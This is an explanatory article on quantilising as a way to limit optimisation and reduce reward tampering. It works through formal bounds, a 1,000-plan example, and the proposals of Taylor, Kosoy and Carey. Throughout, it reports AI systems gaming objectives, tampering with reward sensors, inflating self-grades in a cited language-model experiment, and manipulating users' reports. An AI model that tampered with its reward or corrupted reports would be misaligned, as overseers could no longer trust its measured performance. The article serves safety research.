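# Quantilising over plans to avoid reward tampering

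## Why the most probable plan may be one that tampers with the reward

Quantilising is a proposed way to limit how hard an artificial agent optimises. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced it as an alternative to always taking the option with the highest expected score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a way to keep powerful systems out of "strange and unanticipated shortcuts and edge cases". One such shortcut is reward tampering, also called wireheading, in which a system raises its measured success by interfering with the measurement instead of doing the task.

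Here, a plan is a complete course of action that a system chooses as a unit, and a step is a single action within it. The system ranks plans by a proxy score, a number it can observe or calculate, such as the reward it expects to receive or its estimate of the probability that the plan will succeed. The designers care about a plan's true value, which is how good the plan is by their own intentions and which the system does not observe. The proxy score and true value may agree closely for most plans, and ranking by the proxy is then useful. But a thorough search for the highest proxy score also tends to find the few plans for which the score is badly wrong.

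### Tampering and other kinds of gaming

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that learns from rewards. The robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward, so no amount of cleaning can score higher. The robot can't tell from its rewards alone whether the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes is faulty. The paper classes the shower as a sensory error and reserves "wireheading" for an intelligent agent that hijacks its reward channel. The distinction makes little practical difference once the robot chooses the shower because of the reading, since that plan gets the maximum reward while leaving the house dirty.

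Tampering is related to a larger family of failures. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title's term for behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their cases, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another, a boat in a racing game circled through the same rewarded targets and never finished the race. Neither system tampered with the measurement. The block's bottom face was high and the boat did hit the targets, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to measure.

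*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. This excludes gaming a reward function that works as written. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, for instance by rewriting its code or corrupting the feedback that trains it, or with the information the function receives about the world, for instance by short-circuiting a sensor.

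The boundary between reward tampering and specification gaming is not always sharp. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and an object, which made human evaluators believe it had grasped the object. They attribute the failure to flawed human feedback, but the hand also interfered with what the evaluators could see, which seems to fit the 2021 definition of tampering. Researchers also use the terms differently. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) counts wireheading as a subset of "reward hacking", the broader label that many researchers use for specification gaming.

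The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Africa and Ting point out that a badly chosen objective should be replaced with a better one, while tampering calls for a design in which the agent cannot control its own reward signal. For example, defining a clean house more carefully would not solve the problem with the robot in the shower.

Gaming in the broad sense is common in current systems. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier language models in eight settings where they could game the objective, and found that every model did so in some of them. Using reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to train models to reason raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170% in four pairs of open-source models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar split between proxy and true value in text versions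 of small grid-based games, where frontier models with no training on the games earned high observed reward but failed hidden safety objectives.

Evidence of actual tampering is more limited, but Africa and Ting produced some on a small scale. They trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with the reward set in one of three ways: by an outside score, by an outside score while the model also graded itself without affecting the reward, or by the model's own grade. On summarisation, the Llama model that set its own reward soon received about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy was near 0.05. With an outside score, accuracy was about 0.20. Part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they did not affect the reward, compared with 0.92 when they set it. Tampering also did not always stop a model from doing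 the task. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while it inflated its grades.

The experiment made tampering about as easy as it could be, so it shows that the incentive can lead to tampering but doesn't estimate how often capable systems would tamper elsewhere. Africa and Ting also prove a short result about the incentive. Suppose that a manipulating action is always available and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most some amount below 1. Then an agent that maximises observed reward prefers manipulation in every situation, even if honest work earns almost 1.

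Greater ability can make the problem worse. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a chess-playing agent that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one realises that it can modify its sensors to report a win every time. It favours this plan because it accurately predicts that the plan will earn full reward.

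### Planning as inference

The idea of a "most probable plan" comes from planning as inference, which treats choosing a plan as a question about probabilities. In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) gave actions a prior distribution, the probabilities assigned before considering the goal, and then computed how probable each action would be given that the agent reaches the goal within a set number of steps.

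For whole plans the procedure is short. Give each plan a prior probability, p(plan). Estimate the probability that the plan succeeds if the system carries it out, p(success | plan). Then suppose that success has occurred, and ask by Bayes' rule which plan was probably behind it:

p(plan | success) = p(plan) × p(success | plan) / p(success)

The denominator, p(success), is the sum of p(plan) × p(success | plan) over all plans, and dividing by it makes the plans' probabilities add up to 1. Conditioning on success therefore moves probability towards plans that make success more likely. *Goal-Directed Decision Making with Spiking Neurons*, which is about how brains might plan, describes the same reasoning as assuming that one's actions will yield high rewards and inferring the behaviour that makes this assumption most plausible.

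The prior need not favour good plans. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, stresses that it carries no information about which actions are optimal. It can be uniform or reflect what people usually do. Levine also extends the method from success or failure to graded rewards by making the probability that a step counts as "optimal" grow exponentially with its reward. With a uniform prior and a deterministic world, the most probable course of events is then the one with the highest total reward, so choosing it amounts to ordinary maximisation.

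*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) found that planning methods in the literature are inconsistent. Some look for the single most probable combination of actions and outcomes, while others compute the whole distribution. In all of them, "success" in the formula can only mean success as the system registers it. If standing in the shower makes the sensor report a clean house, the report counts fully as evidence for that plan under Bayes' rule.

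### Two meanings of "action probability"

"Action probability" can mean the estimated probability that an action or plan succeeds, p(success | plan), or the probability that a model assigns to producing the plan, as a language model does for each continuation of a text. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) uses both in a robot controller called SayCan. A language model gives the probability that a skill, such as picking up an object, is useful for the instruction, and a separate function gives the probability that the robot can complete the skill from where it is. The controller combines the two probabilities to choose a skill.

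The probability that a model produces a plan can differ greatly from the plan's estimated probability of success. A model of human housekeepers would almost never produce the plan of standing in the shower to short-circuit a sensor, though that plan's estimated probability of reported success is close to 1. For reward tampering, "most probable" mainly refers to the estimated probability of success, because that is the proxy score by which a system ranks its plans. The probability of producing a plan becomes important once someone has conditioned the model on success. The model then produces plans with probability p(plan | success), which depends on the proxy score, including its errors.

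An estimate for a single step also depends on an assumption about how later steps will be chosen. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) illustrates this with a mountain race. A ridge path forks, with one branch leading to certain success and the other into a chasm. A forest path also forks, but both branches lead to a slower finish that counts as success with probability 3/4. If the runner will choose at random at the fork, the ridge succeeds half the time and the forest looks better, but if the runner will also condition on success at the fork, the ridge always succeeds. An estimate for a complete plan doesn't need such an assumption, because the plan already fixes every step.

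### A thousand plans

A small example shows how a tampering plan can be the most probable one given reported success. A system has 1,000 plans, all equally likely beforehand. One tampers with the measurement and has a 0.99 probability of reported success but a 0 probability of true success. Another 99 are good, with a 0.90 probability of both reported and true success, and the remaining 900 are ordinary, with 0.30 for both. The average probability of reported success is about 0.36, which is the p(success) in Bayes' rule.

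| Kind of plan | Number | Reported success | True success | Probability of each plan, given reported success | Probability of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Good | 99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25% | 24.7% |
| Ordinary | 900 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.083% | 75.0% |

The tampering plan has the highest proxy score. After conditioning on reported success, it is also the most probable plan, though only slightly more probable than each good plan. A system that always picks the most probable plan will therefore tamper every time and never do the task. A system that samples a plan from the same distribution will tamper about once in 364 draws, and its average true success will be about 0.45, compared with 0.36 before conditioning.

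Writers on language models know well that the most probable output can be wholly unlike a typical sample. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of methods for generating text, gives the example of flipping a coin 100 times when it lands heads with probability 0.51. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which hardly anyone would ever see. The survey also reports that exact searches for the most probable translation of a sentence often returned an empty text. In an example from *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the most probable seven-word continuation appears in fewer than one draw in 400.

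Which plan is most probable also depends on the prior. If the tampering plan began with less than about 91% of the probability of a good plan, the good plan would be more probable after conditioning, because 0.91 × 0.99 is roughly 0.90. A maximiser would choose the tampering plan whatever the prior, because it selects only on the proxy score.

Sampling gives no lasting protection if the system keeps sharpening the distribution. Karwowski and Douglas study models that developers retrain on their own goal-conditioned behaviour, and show that in a deterministic environment this works like lowering the sampling temperature, which concentrates probability near the top. In the 1,000-plan example, each further round of conditioning multiplies a plan's weight by its reported success. The tampering plan holds about 2.6% of the probability after ten rounds and about 54% after fifty, by which point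 the sampler is nearly a maximiser.

### Wishful thinking

Conditioning on success can also distort choices without any tampering. When rewards are graded and outcomes are uncertain, the inference may favour risky plans by assuming good luck. This fault is called wishful thinking or optimistic inference. Levine attributes it to the exponential of the reward, which lets one very high possible reward dominate the calculation even when bad outcomes are far more likely.

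Suppose an honest plan earns a reward of 5 for certain, while an attempt to break into the reward system earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. Conditioning weights the honest plan by e⁵, about 148, and the attempt by 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9, about 2,204, so with equal priors the attempt is about fifteen times as probable. Wishful thinking of this kind would favour tampering that is unlikely to succeed but earns a large reward if it does.

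This happens because the calculation conditions both the agent's choices and the world's randomness on success, although the agent controls only its choices. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) describes a correction by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues that holds the environment's probabilities fixed, so that the inference again maximises expected reward. Taylor's proposal avoids the problem because it ranks options by their expected score before drawing one, as Benjamin Kolb notes in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal on putting quantilising into practice. Neither approach changes the rank of the tampering plan in the 1,000-plan example, because that plan reliably corrupts the measurement that determines its rank, and an accurate forecast of the measurement will include the corruption.

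Quantilising still ranks plans by proxy score, but it picks one at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution γ, such as the plans a human would be likely to produce. The probability of tampering is then at most 1/q times its probability under γ. Whether this works depends on how rare tampering is under γ, because q must be small enough to find good plans but large enough to make tampering unlikely.

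## The case for sampling from the top fraction

Taylor's method uses the proxy score to narrow down the plans and leaves the final choice to chance. It has four steps:

1. Choose a base distribution γ, which assigns a probability to every plan. MIRI suggests weighting plans by how likely a human is to carry them out.
2. Estimate the proxy score of each plan and rank the plans from best to worst.
3. Choose a quantile fraction q, above 0 and at most 1. Go down the ranking until the plans covered have a combined probability of q under γ, and discard the rest.
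4. Draw one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to their probabilities under γ, and carry it out.

With q = 1, the system keeps every plan and is an imitator. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the plans that are possible under γ. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes quantilising as a way to move between these two extremes. Taylor writes about "actions", but an action can be a complete plan.

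The fraction in step 3 is a share of probability under γ, so a plan that γ makes unlikely stays unlikely even if it ranks first. If the tampering plan in the 1,000-plan example had a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, a system with q = 0.1 would choose it once in 1,000 draws. A rule based on the scores themselves would lack this protection. If a system kept every plan that scored within 5% of the best, it would choose the tampering plan every time, because no other plan comes that close to 0.99.

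Several plans may tie at the cut-off. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser samples from the top ten of the 1,000 plans. The tampering plan takes one place, and 99 good plans tie for the other nine. Carey notes that Taylor's paper allows any order among tied options. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formula that shares the leftover probability among tied options in proportion to γ, which here gives each of the 99 good plans the same chance. The probability of tampering is 10% under either rule.

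The LessWrong forum's topic page *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The proofs below are exact, but they apply to a system that can rank every plan in γ and sample from the top fraction without error.

### The cap on each plan

The central property of a quantiliser is that no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Write γ(a) for the probability of plan a under the base distribution and Q(a) for the probability that the quantiliser chooses it. There are three cases:

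- If the plan ranks above the cut-off, Q(a) = γ(a)/q. The plans in the top fraction have a combined base probability of q, and dividing by q makes their new probabilities add up to 1.
- If the plan ranks below the cut-off, Q(a) = 0.
- If the plan ties with others at the cut-off, Q(a) is at most γ(a)/q, because only part of the tied group's probability fits into the top fraction.

The last case is that of plans tied at the cut-off. Let A be the combined base probability of the plans above the cut-off, and T that of the tied plans. The quantiliser gives the plans above the cut-off a total probability of A/q, which leaves 1 − A/q for the tied plans. Since A + T is at least q (otherwise the cut-off would be lower), 1 − A/q is at most T/q. The quantiliser divides this probability among the tied plans in proportion to γ, so each tied plan a gets at most γ(a)/q.

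In every case, then, Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

In MIRI's example, a system with the goal of curing cancer could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. If people would try this one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would choose it at most one time in 10,000, however high its proxy score. This limit holds even if nobody foresees the plan or writes a rule against it.

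The same cap follows from Bayes' rule. *Scalable Soft Optimization* describes quantilising as conditioning the base distribution on a score at or above some threshold. The likelihood is then 1 for a plan that meets the threshold and 0 for any other plan, and the denominator is q, the total probability of meeting the threshold. Each plan that meets it therefore gets probability γ(a) × 1/q.

Planning as inference conditions on success, which favours a plan that scores 0.99 over one that scores 0.90, and each repetition increases the advantage. Conditioning instead on a score of at least 0.90 treats the two plans alike, and repeating it has no further effect.

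*Scalable Soft Optimization* calls its version slightly more restrictive than ordinary quantilising, since a threshold can't divide a group of tied plans. In the 1,000-plan example, a threshold can produce only three values of q: 0.001, which keeps only the tampering plan; 0.1, which adds the good plans; and 1, which keeps every plan.

### A bound on hidden costs

Designers usually don't know which plans have harmful effects that the proxy score leaves out. Let c(a) be the hidden harm of plan a, measured as a number that is zero or more. Taylor suggests, for instance, measuring how much worse the plan would be than doing nothing, and setting c(a) to zero if it would be no worse.

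The quantiliser's expected cost is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all plans. Since Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q, and c(a) is never negative, this sum is at most the sum of γ(a) × c(a)/q. That gives

expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ.

MIRI reports that a quantiliser's expected cost is at most 10 times that of imitating γ when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. If a person's plans for running a warehouse cause an average of £2 in unnoticed damage per day, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 that draws on the same plans will cause at most £20 per day on average. The bound holds for every possible cost function, so the designers don't need to know what the damage consists of. They do need some idea of its average under γ, and the bound is of little use if rare disasters make that average enormous.

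*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even though the person picking cannot vouch for any particular apple, but a thorough search for the most extreme apple might turn up only bad ones.

For reward tampering, let the cost be 1 if a plan tampers and 0 if it does not. The expected cost is then the probability of tampering. Under γ this is the base tampering rate ε, so

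probability of tampering under the quantiliser ≤ ε/q.

If q is no larger than ε, the right-hand side is 1 or more and the bound rules nothing out. If q is 100 times ε, the system tampers at most 1% of the time.

### Results for the thousand plans

In the 1,000-plan example, ε is 0.001. The table shows the results of quantilising at five values of q and of sampling after conditioning on reported success.

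| Rule | Plans in the top fraction | Probability of tampering | Reported success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (imitator) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.360 | 0.359 |
| q = 0.5 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.420 | 0.418 |
| q = 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 0.901 | 0.891 |
| q = 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 0.909 | 0.81 |
| q = 0.001 (maximiser) | 1 | 100% | 0.99 | 0 |
| Conditioning on reported success | all, reweighted | 0.27% | 0.450 | 0.448 |

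Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 removes the 900 ordinary plans and raises true success from 0.359 to 0.891, but it also raises the probability of tampering from 0.1% to 1%. No honest plans are better than those left at q = 0.1, so lowering q further only removes good plans and gives the tampering plan a larger share of what remains.

Reported success keeps rising after true success has begun to fall. Between q = 0.1 and q = 0.01, reported success rises by 0.008 while true success drops by 0.081. An operator who saw only the reported figure would have a reason to keep reducing q. *Embedded Agency* warns about this, comparing the acceptable level of risk to a knob. Turning it will "seemingly improve performance, while increasing risk" until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. In the example, the failure comes between the last two values of q.

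Because the tampering plan ranks first, the probability of tampering exactly equals the bound, 0.001/q, at each value of q. The probability would be below the bound if some tampering plans ranked low, for example because they were clumsy and rarely raised the reported score.

The results also depend on the ratio of good plans to tampering plans. Suppose ten plans tampered and 90 were good, with the ordinary plans unchanged. With q = 0.1, the system would tamper 10% of the time, and its true success would fall to 0.81. Quantilising works well in the original example because good plans are 99 times as common as tampering ones.

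### Why no other rule scores higher under the same cap

Other rules could also keep the expected hidden cost to at most 1/q times that under γ for every non-negative cost function. Taylor proved that none of them has a higher expected proxy score than the quantiliser.

The proof first shows that any acceptable rule must keep every individual plan within the cap. Suppose a rule gives some plan more than 1/q times its probability under γ. If only that plan has a hidden cost, the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q times that of γ, so the designer cannot accept the rule.

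When no plan may have a probability above γ(a)/q, the expected score is highest if the top-ranked plan gets as much probability as its cap allows, then the next plan, and so on until the total reaches 1. A rule that left a higher-ranked plan below its cap while giving some probability to a lower-ranked one could raise its expected score by moving probability from the lower plan to the higher one. The total reaches 1 when the plans covered have a combined base probability of q, so this procedure produces the quantiliser.

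In the 1,000-plan example, conditioning on reported success makes the tampering plan about 2.75 times as likely as before, the largest increase for any plan. A quantiliser with the same cap on that increase (q of about 0.364) tampers just as often, 0.27% of the time, but has modestly higher reported success (0.465 against 0.450) and true success (0.462 against 0.448). Conditioning also gives no way to set the amount of risk, because its cap depends on how often plans succeed under γ. No plan can become more than 1/p(success) times as likely, which is about 2.8 here but would be 1,000 for a task that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts.

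Taylor's theorem concerns the proxy score, and it assumes that the designer knows nothing about where the hidden costs lie. Quantilising is for tampering plans that nobody has recognised, because a designer who recognised one would remove it before sampling. With q = 0.01, removing the tampering plan would raise true success from 0.81 to 0.90.

### An adversary who chooses the errors

Taylor later reached the same rule from a different starting point, in which the proxy score estimates true value fairly accurately on average under γ but may be badly wrong about particular plans. The largest average error under γ that the designers consider possible is k. An imaginary adversary who knows how the system chooses decides which plans the proxy misjudges and by how much, keeping the average error within k. The designers want the rule that achieves the best true value against this adversary.

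The adversary uses its whole allowance on overestimates, because making the proxy underestimate a plan would only make the system's results better than expected. Overestimating plan a by x uses γ(a) × x of the allowance and lowers the system's expected true value by Q(a) × x. Each unit of allowance therefore does Q(a)/γ(a) units of damage, so the adversary's best target is the plan whose probability the system has raised the most relative to γ.

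For a quantiliser that ratio is never more than 1/q. This gives a guarantee:

expected true value ≥ expected proxy score − k/q.

A maximiser that always picks a plan with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 picks it 1,000 times as often as the base distribution γ does, so even a tiny average error under γ can cancel the maximiser's whole score. In the example, the tampering plan's score is too high by 0.99. This adds only 0.00099 to the average error under γ, but the maximiser always picks that plan, so its average error is the full 0.99.

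Designers can also use the guarantee to choose q. Suppose the designers of the 1,000-plan system know only that k is at most 0.01. The guaranteed true success is then about 0.35 at q = 1, 0.40 at q = 0.5 and 0.80 at q = 0.1, and no other q gives a better guarantee than 0.1 does. At q = 0.01 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing because a probability is never below zero. If k were above about 0.06, q = 1 would give the best guarantee, and the designers would do better to imitate γ. Taylor's version also lets the system do nothing when no q guarantees a positive result.

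In practice someone has to supply k. *Embedded Agency* lists this among the method's unsolved problems, along with where trusted distributions come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. A designer can compare the proxy with careful human judgement on plans sampled from γ, but a sample of a few hundred could easily miss a plan that occurs once in 1,000 draws.

Any rule that settles on a single plan is also vulnerable to the adversary, as Carey explains in the 2019 post *When to use quantilization*. A natural alternative to quantilising is to add a bonus to each plan's score for being likely under γ, then pick the plan with the highest total. This rule uses both the proxy and the base distribution, but it still picks one plan, and the adversary can put the whole error on that plan. In the 1,000-plan example, all the plans are equally likely and receive the same bonus, so the rule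 picks the tampering plan every time.

The danger grows as the plans become more finely divided. If plans include exact timings or distances, there may be infinitely many of them, each with probability zero under γ. The adversary can then overestimate a single plan by any amount without raising the average error. Carey concludes that in this setting, a rule that picks one plan has no lower limit on its performance. A quantiliser keeps its guarantee however finely the plans are divided, because it spreads its choice over a region with base probability q.

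### Kosoy's proposal for a user's reports

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has applied the bound to a case where a person provides the proxy score. She starts from what she calls the Hippocratic principle, which says that an AI should not make things worse, by the user's own expectations, than they would be if the user handled the task alone.

In her setting, the user is working on a task that will either succeed or fail. The user and the AI share control of an output, such as a keyboard, so the AI can act or hand control back. The user regularly reports forecast probabilities of success and failure over time if the user continues without help. The AI learns to predict both what the user would do and what the user would report.

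An AI that maximised the reported probability of success would have a reason to corrupt the report. It could manipulate the user into false confidence, or break into the channel that carries the reports. One commenter on the proposal gave a milder example, in which the user eats a cannabis brownie and becomes more optimistic about the task but less likely to finish it.

Kosoy proposes quantilising with the user's own policy as the base distribution, meaning the probability that the user would take each course of action when working alone. The AI samples from the top fraction q of this distribution, ranked by the success probability that the user will report afterwards. If the user's own behaviour would lead to a corrupted report with probability ε, the AI's behaviour does so with probability at most ε/q. A reader asked whether q should be more than about twice the expected share of corrupted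 actions, and Kosoy replied that one would probably want "much more than twice". If q were exactly 2ε, the bound would allow corruption half the time.

The user's forecast also gives an upper bound on ε. Kosoy counts a corrupted report as a failure of the task, so if the user correctly expects to fail with probability 1%, ε is at most 1%. With q = 0.2, the AI would then corrupt the report at most 5% of the time, and otherwise it would usually do better than the user alone. The AI can compare this gain with the added risk and choose a q that improves the user's prospects on average. This requires the user's forecast to be accurate about corruption, which is hard to check.

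A forecast of the final outcome would not help much with difficult tasks. People tend to want an AI for tasks they would probably fail at, so their forecast would only weakly limit ε. Genuine success might also be rarer than a corrupted report of success. If a user working alone would succeed once in 10,000 attempts and get a false report of success once in 1,000, ten of every eleven reported successes would be false.

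Kosoy therefore has the AI quantilise only over a short period, after which the user's ordinary behaviour resumes. A user who expects to fail eventually may still be confident that they won't fail this week, and that confidence limits the chance of corruption within the week. If the user then reports better prospects, the improvement is probably real. The AI can then repeat the process, although each new draw carries its own risk.

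Kosoy describes the quantilising strategy as "only an existence proof", showing that at least one strategy satisfies the Hippocratic principle and still helps the user. The AI she specifies instead maximises the user's expected utility, subject to the principle as a constraint. Depending on what the AI can assume about the user, such as that the user is roughly rational, it might find a better strategy than quantilising. In that case, the ε/q bound would not describe its behaviour, and its safety would depend on whether the constraint was sound.

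### Ranking by something other than success

The cap holds however the proxy score ranks the plans, even if the ranking is mistaken or malicious. The ranking determines which plans enter the top fraction, but each plan that enters has its probability multiplied by at most 1/q. A random ranking would on average give the same results as imitation. A ranking that put every tampering plan at the top would produce tampering with probability ε/q, or with certainty if ε exceeded q.

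A system could use a language model as γ, rank plans by the probability the model gives them, and sample from the top 10% of the probability. This achieves nothing in the 1,000-plan example, because all the plans are equally likely. If the system shares the probability equally among them, it still tampers 0.1% of the time.

The result changes if someone has already conditioned the model on success. The tampering plan then ranks first, and its probability is 0.27% instead of the original 0.1%. Sampling from the top 10% multiplies this by 10, so the system tampers about 2.7% of the time, about 27 times as often as under the original base distribution. The tenfold cap still holds, but it applies to the raised probability of 0.27%.

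Good plans make up the rest of the top 10% in this case, and true success is about 0.875. Quantilising the original distribution by reported success, with the same q, gives true success of 0.891 and a tampering probability of only 1%. The extra round of conditioning makes the system both less successful and more likely to tamper.

Repeated quantilising compounds. If a developer trains a model to imitate the top 10% of its plans, and a user then samples from the top 10% of the new model's plans by the same ranking, the result is the top 1% of the original distribution. Tampering can then be up to 100 times as likely as it was originally, rather than 10 times. Anyone who relies on the bound therefore needs to know what selection has already shaped the base distribution γ. Once developers have trained a model to succeed at tasks, it no longer represents what people would do, so the bound is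 the model's own rate of tampering divided by q.

### Handing decisions to a maximiser

Satisficing is an older proposal for limiting optimisation, in which a system accepts any plan that scores above some threshold. MIRI describes quantilising as a formal version of this idea. A common objection to satisficing is that the system might build a maximiser and let it make the decisions. That plan would easily pass the threshold, and satisficing does not rank the plans that pass. For the same reason, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.90 in the 1,000-plan example could choose the tampering plan every time.

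A quantiliser must sample from the top fraction of plans in proportion to γ, and as MIRI puts it, "maximizing is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize". Handing decisions to a maximiser is itself a plan or group of plans, so its probability is capped at 1/q times its probability under γ. If γ gives these plans a combined probability of one in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will delegate to a maximiser at most one time in 10,000, even if delegation has the highest score.

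*Embedded Agency* points out that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds other agents. The cap limits how often it chooses a plan to build a successor, but the ranking favours whichever successor would earn the highest proxy score, and that may be a maximiser. Plans that reach the same result indirectly, such as by editing the system's own code, must also be rare under γ for the cap to keep them unlikely.

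MIRI's argument therefore requires a base distribution under which delegating to a maximiser is "bizarre". A cautious human expert working alone might provide one, but people who routinely hand difficult problems to the most powerful optimiser available would not. If they did so one time in 20, a quantiliser with q = 0.05 could delegate every time without exceeding the cap.

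## The case for imitation or plain optimisation

Quantilising takes more risk than imitation to get a higher proxy score, but it takes less risk than maximising and accepts a lower score in return. Carey asked when this compromise gives a better guarantee than either alternative. That depends on how far, and in which direction, true value can differ from the proxy score.

### The robust reward problem

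Carey divides true value into two parts. The explicit reward is the proxy score, which the system knows. The implicit reward is everything else the designers care about, which it doesn't know:

true value = explicit reward + implicit reward.

A plan whose score is too high has a negative implicit reward. In the 1,000-plan example, the tampering plan has an explicit reward of 0.99 and an implicit reward of −0.99.

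The system also has demonstrations of the task, which Carey treats as draws from the base distribution γ. No strategy could guarantee anything if the implicit reward could take any form, so Carey assumes that the implicit reward averages at least −k over the demonstrations. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will show it in the demonstrations. For example, someone who forgets to tell a house robot not to break vases will seldom break one while showing it how to clean. The robust reward problem is to find the strategy with the highest expected true value in the worst case that this assumption allows.

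Carey's k limits the average after gains and losses offset each other. In Taylor's version, errors in both directions counted against the adversary's limit, so it gained nothing from making plans better than their scores. Here, each plan that is better than its score lets the adversary make another plan worse.

### Three cases

The table gives the guaranteed true value for the 1,000 plans when k is 0.001 and the quantiliser uses q = 0.1. Scores count as amounts of value, so a result can be negative.

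| Limits on implicit reward | Imitator | Quantiliser | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | 0.359 | 0.891 | −0.01 |
| Never below −0.2, no upper limit | 0.359 | 0.701 | 0.79 |
| Never below −0.9, no upper limit | 0.359 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| No limit in either direction | 0.359 | none | none |

If no plan is better than its score, quantilising has the best guarantee. Its expected hidden loss is at most k/q, which is 0.01 here, while the adversary can make the maximiser's single plan worse by 1.

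This result is sensitive to the upper limit. Suppose that plans can be better than their scores by up to c. The discarded plans have a combined base probability of 1 − q, so hidden gains among them can add (1 − q) × c to the average. The adversary can then take the same amount from the plans that the quantiliser keeps, which raises the largest expected loss to

(k + (1 − q) × c)/q.

With c = 0.01, the quantiliser's guarantee falls from 0.891 to about 0.80. If c is above about 0.06, imitation has a better guarantee than any smaller q.

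In the second case, losses have a limit but hidden gains do not. The adversary can impose the largest possible loss on every plan in the top fraction and offset it with hidden gains among the discarded plans. To take 0.2 from each of the top 100 plans, it only has to make the 900 ordinary plans about 0.02 better than their scores. The quantiliser's guarantee is then its average score minus 0.2. A maximiser risks the same loss but has a higher score, so its guarantee is better.

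Imitation has a better guarantee than maximising when the largest possible loss is high, above about 0.63 in this example. Carey proves that no other strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two. The quantiliser's weakness comes from the missing upper limit, not the lower one. If no plan could be better than its score, the quantiliser would still be guaranteed 0.891, however small the largest possible loss.

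With no limits on the implicit reward, only imitation has a guarantee. Any other strategy chooses some plan more often than γ does and another less often. Suppose γ gives two plans equal probability and a system chooses the first 51% of the time. The adversary can set the implicit reward at −1,000 for the first plan and +1,000 for the second. The average under γ is still zero, but the system's expected loss is 20. With a billion in place of 1,000, the expected loss is 20 million.

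### Which case reward tampering fits

Taken alone, reward tampering fits the first case, because its implicit reward is negative. There is also little reason to trust any limit on how large the loss could be. A plan that corrupts the measurement may also stop people from repairing it, and the harm could then far exceed that of one failed task.

The first case also requires that no honest plan be much better than its score. Demonstrations often contain useful habits that nobody thought to reward. A person cleaning a house may stop to check the stove, which takes time and adds nothing to the cleanliness score. A quantiliser that ranks plans by cleanliness might discard most of the plans that include the check, and the loss could be large even though none of the remaining plans tampers.

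One commentator on Carey's argument was not much worried by this, because designers who notice a missing benefit can turn the system off and correct the proxy. That reply works for benefits that people know about and can do without for a while. It works less well when people would discover the missing benefit only through serious harm, such as a house fire started by the stove.

Carey thinks a fully general, autonomous task belongs in the third case, because a plan's effects could spread widely and be very good or very bad. Imitation would then be the only strategy with a guarantee. A narrower task might fit the first case if a modest improvement on human performance is enough, the reward and demonstrations together convey everything important, and the system does not make rare, unrecognised benefits less frequent. Carey leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

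Even in the first case, quantilising is not always the best choice. If the scores of common plans hardly differ, narrowing the selection adds risk for almost no gain, and the designers should imitate. If k is zero, no plan that γ could produce has a hidden loss, so the system can safely maximise over those plans. Quantilising is most useful when fairly common plans score much better than the average, as the 99 good plans do.

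### Why a weighted sum can settle on one bad plan

Many systems combine imitation and optimisation by maximising a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. According to Carey, all published methods for combining the two were variations on this idea. One began with pure imitation, and another ignored demonstrations that were worse than the system's own predicted performance. The designers did not intend these methods to cope with errors in the reward.

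The rule that adds a bonus for likely plans is a simple version. It picks the plan with the highest value of

proxy score + w × ln γ(a),

where γ(a) is the base probability of plan a and the weight w sets the importance of similarity. Suppose the tampering plan has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and each good plan has about 1 in 1,000. Tampering scores 0.09 more than a good plan but loses w × ln 10, or about 2.3w, for being rarer. The rule therefore tampers every time if w is below about 0.039.

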